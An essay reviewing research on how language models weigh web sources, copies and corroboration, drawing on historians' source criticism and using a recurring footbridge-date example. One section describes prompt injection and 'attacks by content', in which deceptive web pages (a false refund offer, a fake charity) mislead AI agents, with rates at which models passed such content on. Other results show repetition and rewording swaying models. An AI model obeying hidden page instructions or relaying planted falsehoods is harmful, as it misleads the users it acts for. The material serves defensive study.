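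The researchers' main difficulty was that the extraction programs misread pages more often than the pages were wrong. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs, some of them poor, produce 12 readings of each nationality from these pages. The researchers' model estimates the accuracy of the programs separately from that of the pages. Three of the programs usually agree with one another, so the model rates them as more accurate and treats many of the "Kenya" readings as extraction errors.

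The researchers gave trust scores to 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. They checked 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 had earned their scores from trivial facts, such as that a Hindi film is in Hindi. Google's PageRank, which measures a page's importance by the links that point to it, was above 0.5 for only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites. By contrast, 14 of 15 gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, though all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

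A county archive that nobody links to could therefore score well, which would never happen if scores depended on frequency in training text. However, the system had no copy detection and treated sites as independent, so forty pages that took their facts from one blog would have counted as confirming one another. The paper described finding copiers among billions of sources as an open problem.

### Agreement among retrieved pages

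Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted truth discovery to use a language model. They ask the model the question once for each source, showing it only that source's documents. They then group answers that mean the same thing and take a vote, weighting each source according to how often it agreed with the winning answer on an earlier set of questions. In one test, two artificial sources said that a television series would return in November 2018 and one said November 2017. An unweighted vote chose 2018, but the weighted vote correctly chose 2017 because the source giving that date had an estimated reliability of 0.89, while the other two had 0.26 and 0.32.

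They also estimated the reliability of three real sources. For one politician, they estimated that 17.5% of the claims examined were true, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact had found 16.5%. The estimates for a second politician and a news account on X were each seven or eight points too low. The results are good, but journalists had already checked many of the claims, and the search engine may well have returned their articles. The method also has no step for detecting copied material.

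An assistant usually has no record for the pages it has just fetched. *CrEst* estimates their credibility from the pages alone. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, use an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings are close together. They imagine a perfectly true document somewhere in that space and estimate how far each retrieved document is from it. For documents i, j and k, the squared distance from i to the truth is

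½(δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ),

where δᵢⱼ is the squared distance between i and j. A document's credibility is 1 divided by its distance from the truth. The researchers repeat this with several embedding models. They either give the language model the scores as labels or use them to change how much attention it pays to each document.

The gains were uneven. With labels, Mistral 7B's accuracy on PopQA rose from 60.3% to 63.5%. Gemma 7B's rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on the same questions but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one document.

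The formula holds only if documents stray from the truth independently, so it fails for exact copies. Suppose i and j are identical and k is an independent page at a squared distance of 4 from both. The estimated distance from the truth is ½(0 + 4 − 4) = 0 for each copy and ½(4 + 4 − 0) = 4 for the independent page. The copies therefore get unlimited credibility, while the independent page gets 0.25. Using more embedding models would not help, since they all place identical texts at the same point.

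Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half the retrieved documents are unreliable, which they consider rare. For a question about the Tarnholt footbridge, 40 of the 43 retrieved documents would be unreliable.

The most serious objection to scoring sources by agreement is that people who coordinate a falsehood agree with one another perfectly. Copy detection is the natural reply, and Dong and colleagues tested how well it resists deliberate attack. They took 25 simulated sites and added falsifiers who all gave the same false answer to one question. A thousand falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not change the result. But four were enough if their leader was right about everything else and the others filled in a fifth of their entries at random. Changing five answers at once took more than 700 falsifiers of this kind. Copy detection therefore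 works well against wholesale copying but badly against people who build up a good record and then tell one lie.

Checking sites against known facts also helps. When the Google researchers set the initial accuracies by comparing sites with Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error of their model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, so this result probably overstates the benefit. Still, the comparison prevents a group of sites from getting a high score just by agreeing with one another, at least on subjects that Freebase covers.

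### Evidence about the outlet

A historian would want to know who owns a newspaper and what it has got wrong before. Michael Schlichtkrull found that a popular chatbot denied war crimes after retrieving Syrian state news. His 2024 paper, *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed giving the model a short report on each outlet, including its ownership, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks.

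His program runs seven fixed searches about the outlet and extracts an answer from each of the top 30 results. A language model then adds these answers to the report one at a time. He compared the reports with 1,000 by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-3.5 included 26.1% of the facts in the volunteers' reports with search and 22.7% without it. The scoring was imperfect, since the volunteers' reports scored only 84.1% against themselves, but GPT-3.5's reports clearly lacked most of the facts.

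Even these thin reports changed the answers. Schlichtkrull collected controversial questions and questions about known misinformation, and found two web pages that disagreed on each. GPT-4 answered from one page at a time, with and without a report on the page's publisher. Eleven researchers in fact-checking and related fields made 220 comparisons, preferring the answer written with the report 165 times and the answer written without it 26 times. They also rated the answers written with reports as less misleading (1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). Schlichtkrull did not measure whether the answers were correct, and fact-checking researchers may simply like answers that discuss their sources.

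The reports also come from web pages, which need checking in turn. Schlichtkrull calls this "turtles all the way down" and concedes that his method can establish trust only for a user who already trusts some sources. Historians who trace a chain of informants have the same difficulty.

Other researchers give the model only a label for each document's credibility. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as having high, medium or low credibility. Existing models made little use of the labels, so the researchers trained models to use them. They labelled the documents in existing question-answering datasets and had GPT-3.5 write explanations of the right answers that referred to the labels. They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to produce these explanations.

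In one of their tests, each multiple-choice question about the news came with one real article and three fake ones. ChatGPT answered 23.1% of the questions correctly without labels, slightly worse than guessing among the four options, and 40.8% with them. The best trained model reached 61.3%, while an untrained model of the same size and family scored 31.5% with the same labels. The training labels had reflected only each document's relevance to the question, so the models had learned to follow labels in general. But the researchers had created the fake articles themselves, so they knew which ones to mark as low. On three other datasets, replacing automatic labels with perfect ones raised one trained model's score by an average of 14 percentage points, so label quality was a major limit.

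Langlois and Seignobos's objection to judging authors wholesale also applies to any label that covers a whole outlet. *TRACE*, a system for rating web text, starts from such labels. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 140,000 statements to score each one's reliability from 0.1 to 1.0. Each statement's starting score was a weighted average of its outlet's ratings from three organisations that rate news media. The researchers then damaged some of the texts and multiplied their scores by the share of information that survived. They multiplied a score by 0.4 when they swapped words for their opposites and by 0.85 when they added spelling mistakes.

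Under this scheme, each sentence takes the rating of its outlet, so a false sentence in an outlet rated 0.9 scores higher than a true one in an outlet rated 0.5. The model learns to predict these scores from the text alone, so it may mark down the schoolteacher's letter for bad spelling. A second model then writes reasons for the score. When the researchers changed the score before passing it on, the reasons changed to match in 89% of cases. They present this as a sign that the two models work together. It also means the reasons would sound equally convincing for a wrong score, which defeats the purpose of a verdict that people can inspect.

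Two of the other systems partly answer the objection. A written background check can describe an outlet as unreliable only on health care, or only about one of its advertisers. The Google system could score a site separately for each kind of fact, so it might rate a site high on birthdays but low on nationalities. Bloch judged witnesses by subject in much the same way. But the Google system often had too little data for separate scores, since 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five statements. It merged small sources to get a usable score, which brings back the rating of whole sites.

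### Lies as a security problem

AI agents now search, buy and book on behalf of users, which gives other people a reason to deceive the agents. Security researchers have mostly worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction to the agent in a web page. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can instead lie. A website might falsely promise to refund 90% of the price of an airline ticket after three days. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not flag that page, and the lie can be worded just like an honest offer. To protect the user, the agent has to find out whether the claim is true and who is making it.

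Schlichtkrull proposes a procedure with five steps, most of them borrowed from automated fact-checking. The agent chooses which claims are worth checking, searches for other evidence, investigates the sources, decides what to believe and explains the decision to the user. To test the need for it, he wrote 60 scenarios in which a search returned a deceptive document, such as an appeal from a fake charity. Nineteen models had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. These are the shares of deceptive documents that four of them passed on:

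| Model | No help | With a fact-check | With a warning about the source | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

For all 19 models, a warning about the source worked better than a sentence refuting the claim. This is encouraging for source criticism, but Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings and refutations himself. An agent would have to find them itself, and he notes that the best automated fact-checkers got only 60–65% of real claims right. Every document in the test was deceptive, so a model that rejected anything with a warning attached would have had a perfect score. The test can't show how many honest pages such a model would reject.

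Timing also matters for security because fake charities appear within hours of a disaster, before anyone has written about them. A new charity, honest or not, has no record to check, and neither does a railway inspector's logbook scanned last week. Hwang and colleagues save time by consulting only the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But an assistant that did this for the Tarnholt footbridge could easily leave out all three eyewitnesses.

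### What the model already believes

Grading the pages doesn't change the model's weights. A model that learned "1911" from forty pages may still answer 1911 after reading the logbook. Pan, Cao and colleagues point out that outdated pages often agree with what a model learned in training, which encourages the model to prefer them. Hwang and colleagues found that models sometimes answered from memory even when told to use only the documents provided. To address this, they use a separate program that checks each answer against the documents and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know".

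More broadly, an ordinary program can weigh the sources instead of the model. The model reads one document at a time and reports the date it gives, and the program discounts the copies and adds up the evidence. Errors in the model's weights then matter less, because reading "1912" in a logbook requires very little knowledge about Tarnholt. Users can also see and dispute every step of the calculation.

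The weights still affect which documents reach that stage. An agent can't investigate everything it reads, so it needs a quick way to decide what to check. Schlichtkrull describes a proposal to discard a retrieved document when the model is very confident that it is false. A model that is 93% sure of 1911 might then discard the logbook before counting it as evidence. The proposal would work for the footbridge only if the model's confidence already reflected how well attested the date was. When the assistant answers without searching, it has no pages to grade, so its answer depends only on the weights.

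## The case against carrying the historians' rules over to the web

Historians developed their rules in archives, where they could spend weeks on one question and most documents had an author and a date. Web pages often have neither, and an assistant has only seconds. Skeptics can therefore accept the whole argument from probability and still deny that a model could apply it to forty web pages about a footbridge. They can cite a theorem, a long dispute among biblical scholars, an experiment in which historians misjudged websites, and the many true facts that only one source records.

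### Copies and witnesses can look identical

The theorem comes from Bara's *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). In computer security, a Sybil attack is one person posing as many users. Bara's "epistemic Sybil" is an extra report that adds no information about the truth for someone who already has the earlier reports, even if its wording and author are new.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. Two sources both report that the claim is true. If the second copied the first, there is really only one report, and the probability of the claim is 0.80. If they are independent, both are right with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability of the claim is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The two reports look the same in both cases. A rule that sees only the reports has to give the same answer each time,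 so it can't be right in both. Its best compromise is 0.87, about 0.07 away from each correct answer. For sources with accuracy p, the smallest possible error is half the gap between the correct answers:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

The rule in the theorem even knows how accurate the sources are, which a real model would have to estimate.

However, the theorem doesn't prevent a model from being right on average. If half of all such pairs are copies, a model that can't identify the copies should give agreeing reports a probability of about 0.86. It would then be well calibrated, but it would still treat copied and corroborated claims alike.

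The theorem also concerns a single yes-or-no answer, which carries no trace of its origin. Whole pages contain more clues, such as the shared mistakes that Dong and colleagues used to find copying among online bookshops. Bara accepts that similar texts are more likely to have a common origin, but denies that similarity can settle the question in general. To test this, he had a small language model read invented memos about a company's revenue and estimate the total. He took four reports, based on either one memo or four, and replaced their reasoning with stock text worded either alike or differently. A program then grouped the reports by how similar this text was. Varying the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.04. But the stock text contained nothing from the memos, so it gave the program no clues to the reports' origins.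 The test shows that wording can mislead, but not how often shared mistakes would reveal copying on real web pages.

The theorem applies unless the model has information from outside the reports. A record of origins would show which reports share an origin. A fuller record of how each report came about could show that a report draws only on others the model has already counted, in which case the model can safely ignore it. If a report shares an origin with others but doesn't draw only on them, the model also needs an estimate of how strongly their errors are correlated. For example, two people who read the same logbook may each notice something the other missed, so the second report can add a little.

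Bara measured the value of this information by combining the revenue estimates into 95% intervals, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the intervals contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, a formula that assumed the estimates were independent produced intervals that contained it only 26.3% of the time. With a formula that accounted for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85% and 94% however many estimates were used. When the formula also accounted for the language model's tendency to repeat its own reading mistakes, the rate stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%.

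Few web pages come with such records, and the records can be wrong. Two pages with different recorded origins may both depend on an unrecorded one, like the constable in Tarnholt, or on an agreement between outlets to publish the same falsehood. Authors who want to look independent can also hide what they copied. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes a Virginia school textbook that said thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. The author told the Washington Post that she had done her research online, where her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. A model that found the claim in the textbook and on a website might well have counted them as two independent sources.

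The loss of lineage is a problem for every view, including trust in frequency. A model that counts pages treats each page as independent of the others, which is usually a bad assumption on the web.

### A quarrel among biblical scholars

Scholars of the historical Jesus turned source criticism into a set of named tests, the criteria of authenticity. One is multiple attestation, and another is embarrassment, which favours stories that early Christians would not have wanted to invent. If these tests don't work for the scholars who have relied on them most, developers have little reason to copy them.

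The New Testament scholar Morna Hooker objected to the criteria in the early 1970s. According to DTS Voice, she argued that they developed from tools for analysing literary units, which were not designed to assess history. In a review of *Jesus, Criteria, and the Demise of Authenticity*, a 2012 essay collection that took up her argument, Blomberg notes that other scholars largely ignored her.

Keith, one of the collection's editors, argues in *The Narratives of the Gospels and the Historical Jesus* that people interpret the past whenever they remember it, so no uninterpreted layer exists beneath the Gospels. He is answering scholars of the 1950s and 1960s who concluded that they could take a saying out of its Gospel, test it and arrive at an uninterpreted fact about Jesus. They were successors to the form critics, who believed that stories about Jesus circulated as separate units before the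 Gospel writers put them in order. Helen Bond, whom Patheos quotes in *Helen Bond on the Criteria of Authenticity in Historical Jesus Research*, also wants to abandon the "piecemeal approach" and understand each source on its own merits. Langlois and Seignobos instead judge one statement at a time, so a developer who wanted to follow "the historians" would first have to choose which ones.

Other critics object to multiple attestation itself. Eve (2005), in *Meier, miracle and multiple attestation*, sees little logical reason why multiple attestation alone should indicate reliability, and suspects that Jesus's miracles have fewer independent sources than users of the criterion suppose. In *Interview with Mark Goodacre (Part I)* (Anthony, 2012), Goodacre finds it absurd to call a story both embarrassing and multiply attested, presumably because embarrassed writers would have left it out. He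 also doubts that early Christian communities were isolated enough to produce independent sources. Richard Carrier, who wants to replace the historians' criteria with Bayes's theorem, quotes the scholar Dale Allison in Bible and Interpretation (2012), who concluded that the criteria "have not led to any uniformity".

Historians in general may have no agreed standards either. Fischer (1970), in *Historians' Fallacies*, wrote that canons of historical proof are "neither widely observed nor generally agreed upon", and that historians have no equivalent of the great legal treatises on evidence. He offered seven rules of thumb, which he thought good historians already followed by instinct. Most are familiar, such as the rules to prefer the evidence closest to the event and to compare a claim's probability with that of the alternatives.

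One of Fischer's rules is that negative evidence is no evidence at all. Bloch disagreed in practice, since he counted it against Marbot that the officer left his exploit out of his application for promotion. Probability theory can sometimes settle such disagreements between historians, and here it supports Bloch. If Marbot would have mentioned a real exploit nine times out of ten, the omission is ten times as likely for a story he invented later as for a true one, so it divides the odds that the story is true by ten.

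Defenders of the criteria reply that everyone uses them. Ehrman, in *Why Do Historians Treat Jesus Differently from Every Other Historical Figure*, writes that biographers of Jefferson or Seneca follow the same guidelines without naming them, though he adds that a story with many sources can still be false. Burr (2023), in *Authenticating Criteria in Jesus Research and Beyond*, compared Jesus researchers with other historians and concluded that such criteria are inherent in historical work. The dispute continues, and the programme for IBR's November 2026 session, *Historical Jesus Research*, accuses recent critics of using "hidden criteria" themselves.

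The two sides agree more on the principle than on how to use it. Goodacre thinks everyone should like multiple attestation in general, because nobody would prefer a late story with one source to an early story with several. Keith says he doesn't object to methodological principles as such. Some defenders now describe the criteria as a way of judging probabilities instead of certifying facts. Keith replies that this doesn't fit the logic behind the criteria. His reply matters less for a language model, which only has to assign one probability to 1911 and another to 1912.

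The Gospels are also an unusually hard case. Ehrman describes them as accounts written decades after the events by people who had never met Jesus, using stories that had passed from person to person across several countries. A lot of web text is arguably like this too, but developers, unlike biblical scholars, can test a rule on claims whose truth they already know and drop it if it fails.

### Historians on live websites

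To test how well historians apply their skills online, Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. The participants could search the web freely and had five or ten minutes for each of the tasks described here. Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that he and McGrew had expected the historians and students to be experts.

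In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task concerned minimumwage.com, a site that names a nonprofit research institute as its sponsor. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both the site and the institute. In a third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against California's system of teacher tenure. The researchers scored what participants concluded:

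| Task and maximum score | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College website (2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy website (2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage site, before any hint (4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Who paid for the lawsuit (4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact checker considered the Academy more reliable, while five historians did not clearly choose either and 60% of the students preferred the College. All the fact checkers traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm, as did six historians and 40% of the students. In the lawsuit task, the students were the fastest to identify the main backer, Silicon Valley entrepreneur David Welch, but the fact checkers were more likely to confirm his name with a reliable source.

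The fact checkers did better mainly because they left the page. On the College's website, they spent an average of 32 seconds on the opening page before looking up what others had written about the organisation. One left after eight seconds and returned to the article only once he knew who had published it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The historians were more likely to stay and study the page, where the name, the logo and the .org address impressed them. Seven of the ten commented on the references at the end of the article.

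This was poor source criticism by the manuals' standards. Their first step is to establish who wrote a document, and a logo is no better proof of that than a signature. The fact checkers followed the manuals more closely. One read on a reference site that the institute sponsoring minimumwage.com was a front. She followed the citation to a radio interview with a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. She traced the claim to an eyewitness in a little over two minutes.

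One historian failed because he followed his training. He went to a primary source, the court filing, and read it for nearly three minutes, but it never mentioned Welch. Fischer's rule of relevance, that evidence has to answer the question at hand, explains the mistake. The filing was close to the legal dispute but not to the payments. A model that simply preferred primary sources would make the same mistake.

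Lateral reading also departs from the manuals. The fact checkers relied on Wikipedia and the press, which are mostly second-hand, and they judged whole organisations instead of single statements. In the first two tasks, participants earned points for finding out who was behind a website, not for checking whether an article was correct. An organisation with an agenda can still report a figure accurately, so the study doesn't show that fact checkers judge individual claims better than historians do.

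The groups were small, and two of the ten historians worked much like the fact checkers. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a larger sample or other websites might have given different results. Some historians also struggled with search engines. One typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and no quotation marks, and found only pages by the organisation she was trying to investigate. A model with a good search tool could avoid that kind of search failure.

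The experiment therefore counts more against reading a page closely before checking its author than against source criticism. Schlichtkrull's background checks on news outlets already follow the fact checkers' order. But lateral reading works only if other people have written about a source, and it can mislead when the other pages are copies. For example, someone who left the tourism site to check the date of the Tarnholt flood would find 39 pages that gave the same date.

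### Facts with one good source

A model that insists on several witnesses will reject many true facts. Goodacre argues that early, reliable stories about Jesus are more likely to have one source than several. In his example, Jesus spits in Mark, one of the earliest sources, but not in Matthew or Luke, and Goodacre thinks Mark may be right. Goodacre doesn't mention that Jesus also spits in John's Gospel, which may or may not count as a second source, depending on whether John knew Mark. His general point still applies to the web, where a birthday may appear in only one obituary.

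The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose users ask a model about 1,000 obscure claims. Two independent witnesses support 100 of them, and 98% of these are true. Another 500 rest on one good source, such as a parish register, and 95% are true. The last 400 rest on one poor source, such as an unsourced blog post, and half are true. The model can follow one of three rules:

| Rule | True claims stated | False claims stated | True claims lost | False claims refused |
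|---|---|---|---|---|
| State every claim | 773 | 227 | 0 | 0 |
| Require two independent witnesses | 98 | 2 | 675 | 225 |
| Also accept one good source | 573 | 27 | 200 | 200 |

The two-witness rule avoids nearly every error but discards 675 of the 773 true claims. It rejects 25 more false claims than the third rule, but also 475 more true ones, or 19 true claims for every false one. That is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than 19 right answers do good. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, this means a confidence threshold above 95%.

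The two-witness rule could work even worse in practice, because a model that can't recognise copies would count each page as a separate witness. It would then refuse to answer from the parish register but accept a blog post that other sites had copied.

Defenders of the historians' rules can reply that the rules don't demand two witnesses, since one excellent witness can be worth several mediocre ones. Even Langlois and Seignobos keep a statement that has only one source, reporting it cautiously as "Thucydides states". A model could likewise give the date, name the register and express 95% confidence. For a claim from the blog, it could name the blog and express 50% confidence. The user would then lose none of the true claims. The manual's demand for a known author, place or date is harder to carry over, because taken literally it would mean treating much of the web as worthless.

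This reply assumes that the model can tell a good source from a poor one. If it misjudged a fifth of the good single sources and a fifth of the poor ones, it would state 420 true claims and 60 false ones from the sources it considered good, so only 87.5% of those claims would be true. If it sorted the sources at random, the figure would be 75%. In either case, a user who needed at least 90% confidence would be better off with the two-witness rule, unless the model named the source and let the user judge it.

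## Do models count copies as independent witnesses?

Language models need to be taught the historians' rule about copies only if they don't already treat a reprint as the same evidence as the original. An assistant that counts every reprint as a new witness will grow more confident in the wrong year as it finds more of the forty Tarnholt pages. Several studies from 2026 test how models treat copies by placing them in the prompt, where researchers can change the number of copies and keep everything else the same.

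### One report and three reprints

Metales and colleagues, whose detector linked almost a fifth of news articles to a near-copy elsewhere, also tested how models judge such copies. They wrote claims about people who don't exist, such as where someone called Ta Tasken was born, so the models had no knowledge of their own to draw on. Each model read one or more reports from invented outlets and answered True or False. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

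| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three rewordings | Three copies and a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The note told the model that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the test measures how much reports influence a model, not whether it can recognize a false claim.

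A model that followed the historians' rules would accept a claim as often after three copies of a report as after one report. Neither of the two smaller models came close to this. Llama 3.2 changed its answer to True on 52 of the 80 claims when it saw three copies, and never changed one away from True. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three copies, but the rise was too small to be statistically clear. It accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, so someone could get around its caution about copies by rewording them.

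The True or False format did not cause the effect. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for 68% of the claims after one report and 4% after three copies.

A note saying that the reports shared a source had no effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It had accepted 64% of claims after one report, but with the note it accepted none, not even the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story instead of using it to count sources. Notes also lowered its confidence more readily than they raised it. A false note that the copies were independent made no clear difference, whereas a note calling three reworded reports rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%.

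A plain table listing the outlet and original wire story for each report worked better than the note for two of the models. With the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 49% of the claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 42%, but phi4 still accepted 88%.

Both smaller models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain this for phi4, which accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of its answers to ten copies ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but it still accepted only 61% when the researchers excluded those answers. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious. phi4's acceptance also fell, from 90% to 55%, when the researchers put the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News on three identical reports. This drop is sensible, because rival newsrooms would not normally write the same words.

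### Repeating a source without adding one

The copies in that experiment usually came from different outlets, so a model might have counted the outlets and ignored the repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the two. They gave 13 open models two tables of facts about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one value, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between them. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally preferred the agency. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

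| Support for the social media version | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points |

The models responded to repeated text and hardly at all to how many people it came from. The first two arrangements contain the same evidence, so they should have had the same effect, and the third adds no evidence. Yet showing one user's table twice shifted the models' preferences about five times as far as naming a second user, and was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media version.

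Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preference.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found the same weakness with real documents about disputed questions. Showing six models four copies of a record instead of one moved them 9 to 52 percentage points towards the answer it supported. When three of the models wrote out an answer and a sentence of explanation, the extra copies still moved their answers by 16 to 21 points.

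They then showed that a passage can gain weight without any copying. They took 160 words from one document and presented them either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. The same words in the same order were 10 to 33 points more persuasive as four records. The opposite error occurred when the 160 words came from four separate documents, where merging them into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

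Some of this effect came from formatting, because four records need more headings and labels than one. In a stricter version, the researchers matched the length and layout of the two prompts exactly. The effect stayed in the same direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 1 and 13 points, and four of the comparisons were too uncertain to rule out zero. Even a small effect matters for search, because many assistants split long pages into pieces before reading them. A long page about the Tarnholt footbridge could have more influence than the railway inspector's short entry simply because it is split into more pieces.

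In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, however, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that nine models largely discounted the second copy of a calculator's message. They gave models arithmetic problems along with someone else's answer. For 4 × 28 + 15, for example, a calculator might report 137 when the answer is 127. They then measured how far each message moved the model's odds between the two answers.

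The models did respond to a different second message, such as a user's sentence after the calculator's report, but they gave it less weight than the first. If the two messages were equally persuasive on their own, the second would add roughly 30–60% as much as the first. An independent second witness should add as much as the first on the log-odds scale, so these models may undervalue real corroboration. This is uncertain because a user who reports 137 might have read it off the calculator.

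### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, as did Kawada and Kellis, but the two studies got opposite results on exact repeats. Schuster and colleagues swayed Llama 3.2, along with 12 other models, by repeating one user's table. But when Metales and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 three copies from a single outlet, it accepted none of the false claims, though it had accepted some after one report.

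One difference is that Llama 3.2 was choosing between two versions in the first case and judging a single claim in the second. A model with no reason to prefer either version may choose the one it has read more often, whereas a model judging a single claim can reject it.

Prior belief also matters. A model can compute 4 × 28 + 15, so it has its own answer to compare with the calculator's. Metales and colleagues saw a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar facts. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims about well-known facts from 7% to 24%, but raised its acceptance of false claims about invented people from almost zero to 90%. Copies therefore mislead a model most when it has little prior information about the subject. Few models would have any information about a footbridge in Tarnholt, and any they had would probably come from the same forty pages.

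The effects of wording and outlet names varied by model. Llama 3.2 accepted copies only when they came from several outlets. phi4 accepted 62% of claims when three copies came from one outlet and 90% when they came from three, so both repetition and variety of outlets affected its answers. Outlet names had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wording had a large one. Web copies usually have different addresses and often different wording, which makes them more persuasive than the exact repeats used in most of these tests.

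Some models have no stable rule for counting witnesses, and even the order of the reports can reverse the result. Liu and colleagues wrote four reports about invented products in different styles, all based on one marketing brief. Giving each report its own record made the reports more persuasive to three models and less persuasive to a fourth, Mistral 7B. When the reports came from four independent tests of a product, separate records raised their influence on Qwen3 8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

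### When counting each source once is wrong

Telling the model to count each source once is right for exact copies, but two reports from one source may each contain something new. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which they could calculate exactly how much each report should count.

The model has to estimate the probability that the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question is yes. There are two sources, and each forms a view that is right with probability a. Each source then sends three reports of its view, and each report gets garbled, turning yes into no or the reverse, with probability e. A report is right if the source was right and the report is intact, or if the source was wrong and the garbling happened to correct it. The researchers chose a and e so that every report is right 65% of the time:

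a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.65.

They varied the dependence, or the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. At a dependence of 0, both sources always know the answer and errors come only from garbling, so the six reports are independent. At a dependence of 1, nothing is garbled and each source's three reports are perfect copies.

| Dependence | Source is right | Report is garbled | Worth of three agreeing reports |
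|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.0 |

The last column gives the number of independent reports that would provide the same evidence. The rule of thumb k/[1 + (k − 1)r], where k = 3 is the number of reports and r is the dependence, gives 1.9 and 1.4 for the middle rows, so it slightly overestimates this number here.

The researchers gave the models all these numbers and asked for a probability, first without advice and then with a count-once instruction to use only each source's earliest report, treat it as right 65% of the time and ignore the rest.

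Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start and all six reports say yes. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds of yes by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and all six together multiply them by about 41, for a probability of 97.6%. A model that follows the instruction uses only two of the reports, which multiply the odds by 3.4 and give 77.5%. That is correct if the reports are perfect copies, but if they are independent, it ignores two-thirds of the evidence.

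Without the instruction, nearly all the answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability. When given the instruction, both models followed it in every case, which made their answers less accurate. The table shows how much the instruction reduced the average squared distance from the exact probability for these two models and for a smaller one, Claude Haiku 5.5. A negative number means that the instruction made the answers less accurate.

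| Dependence | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.044 | −0.030 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 | −0.007 |
| 0.6 | −0.012 | +0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.030 |

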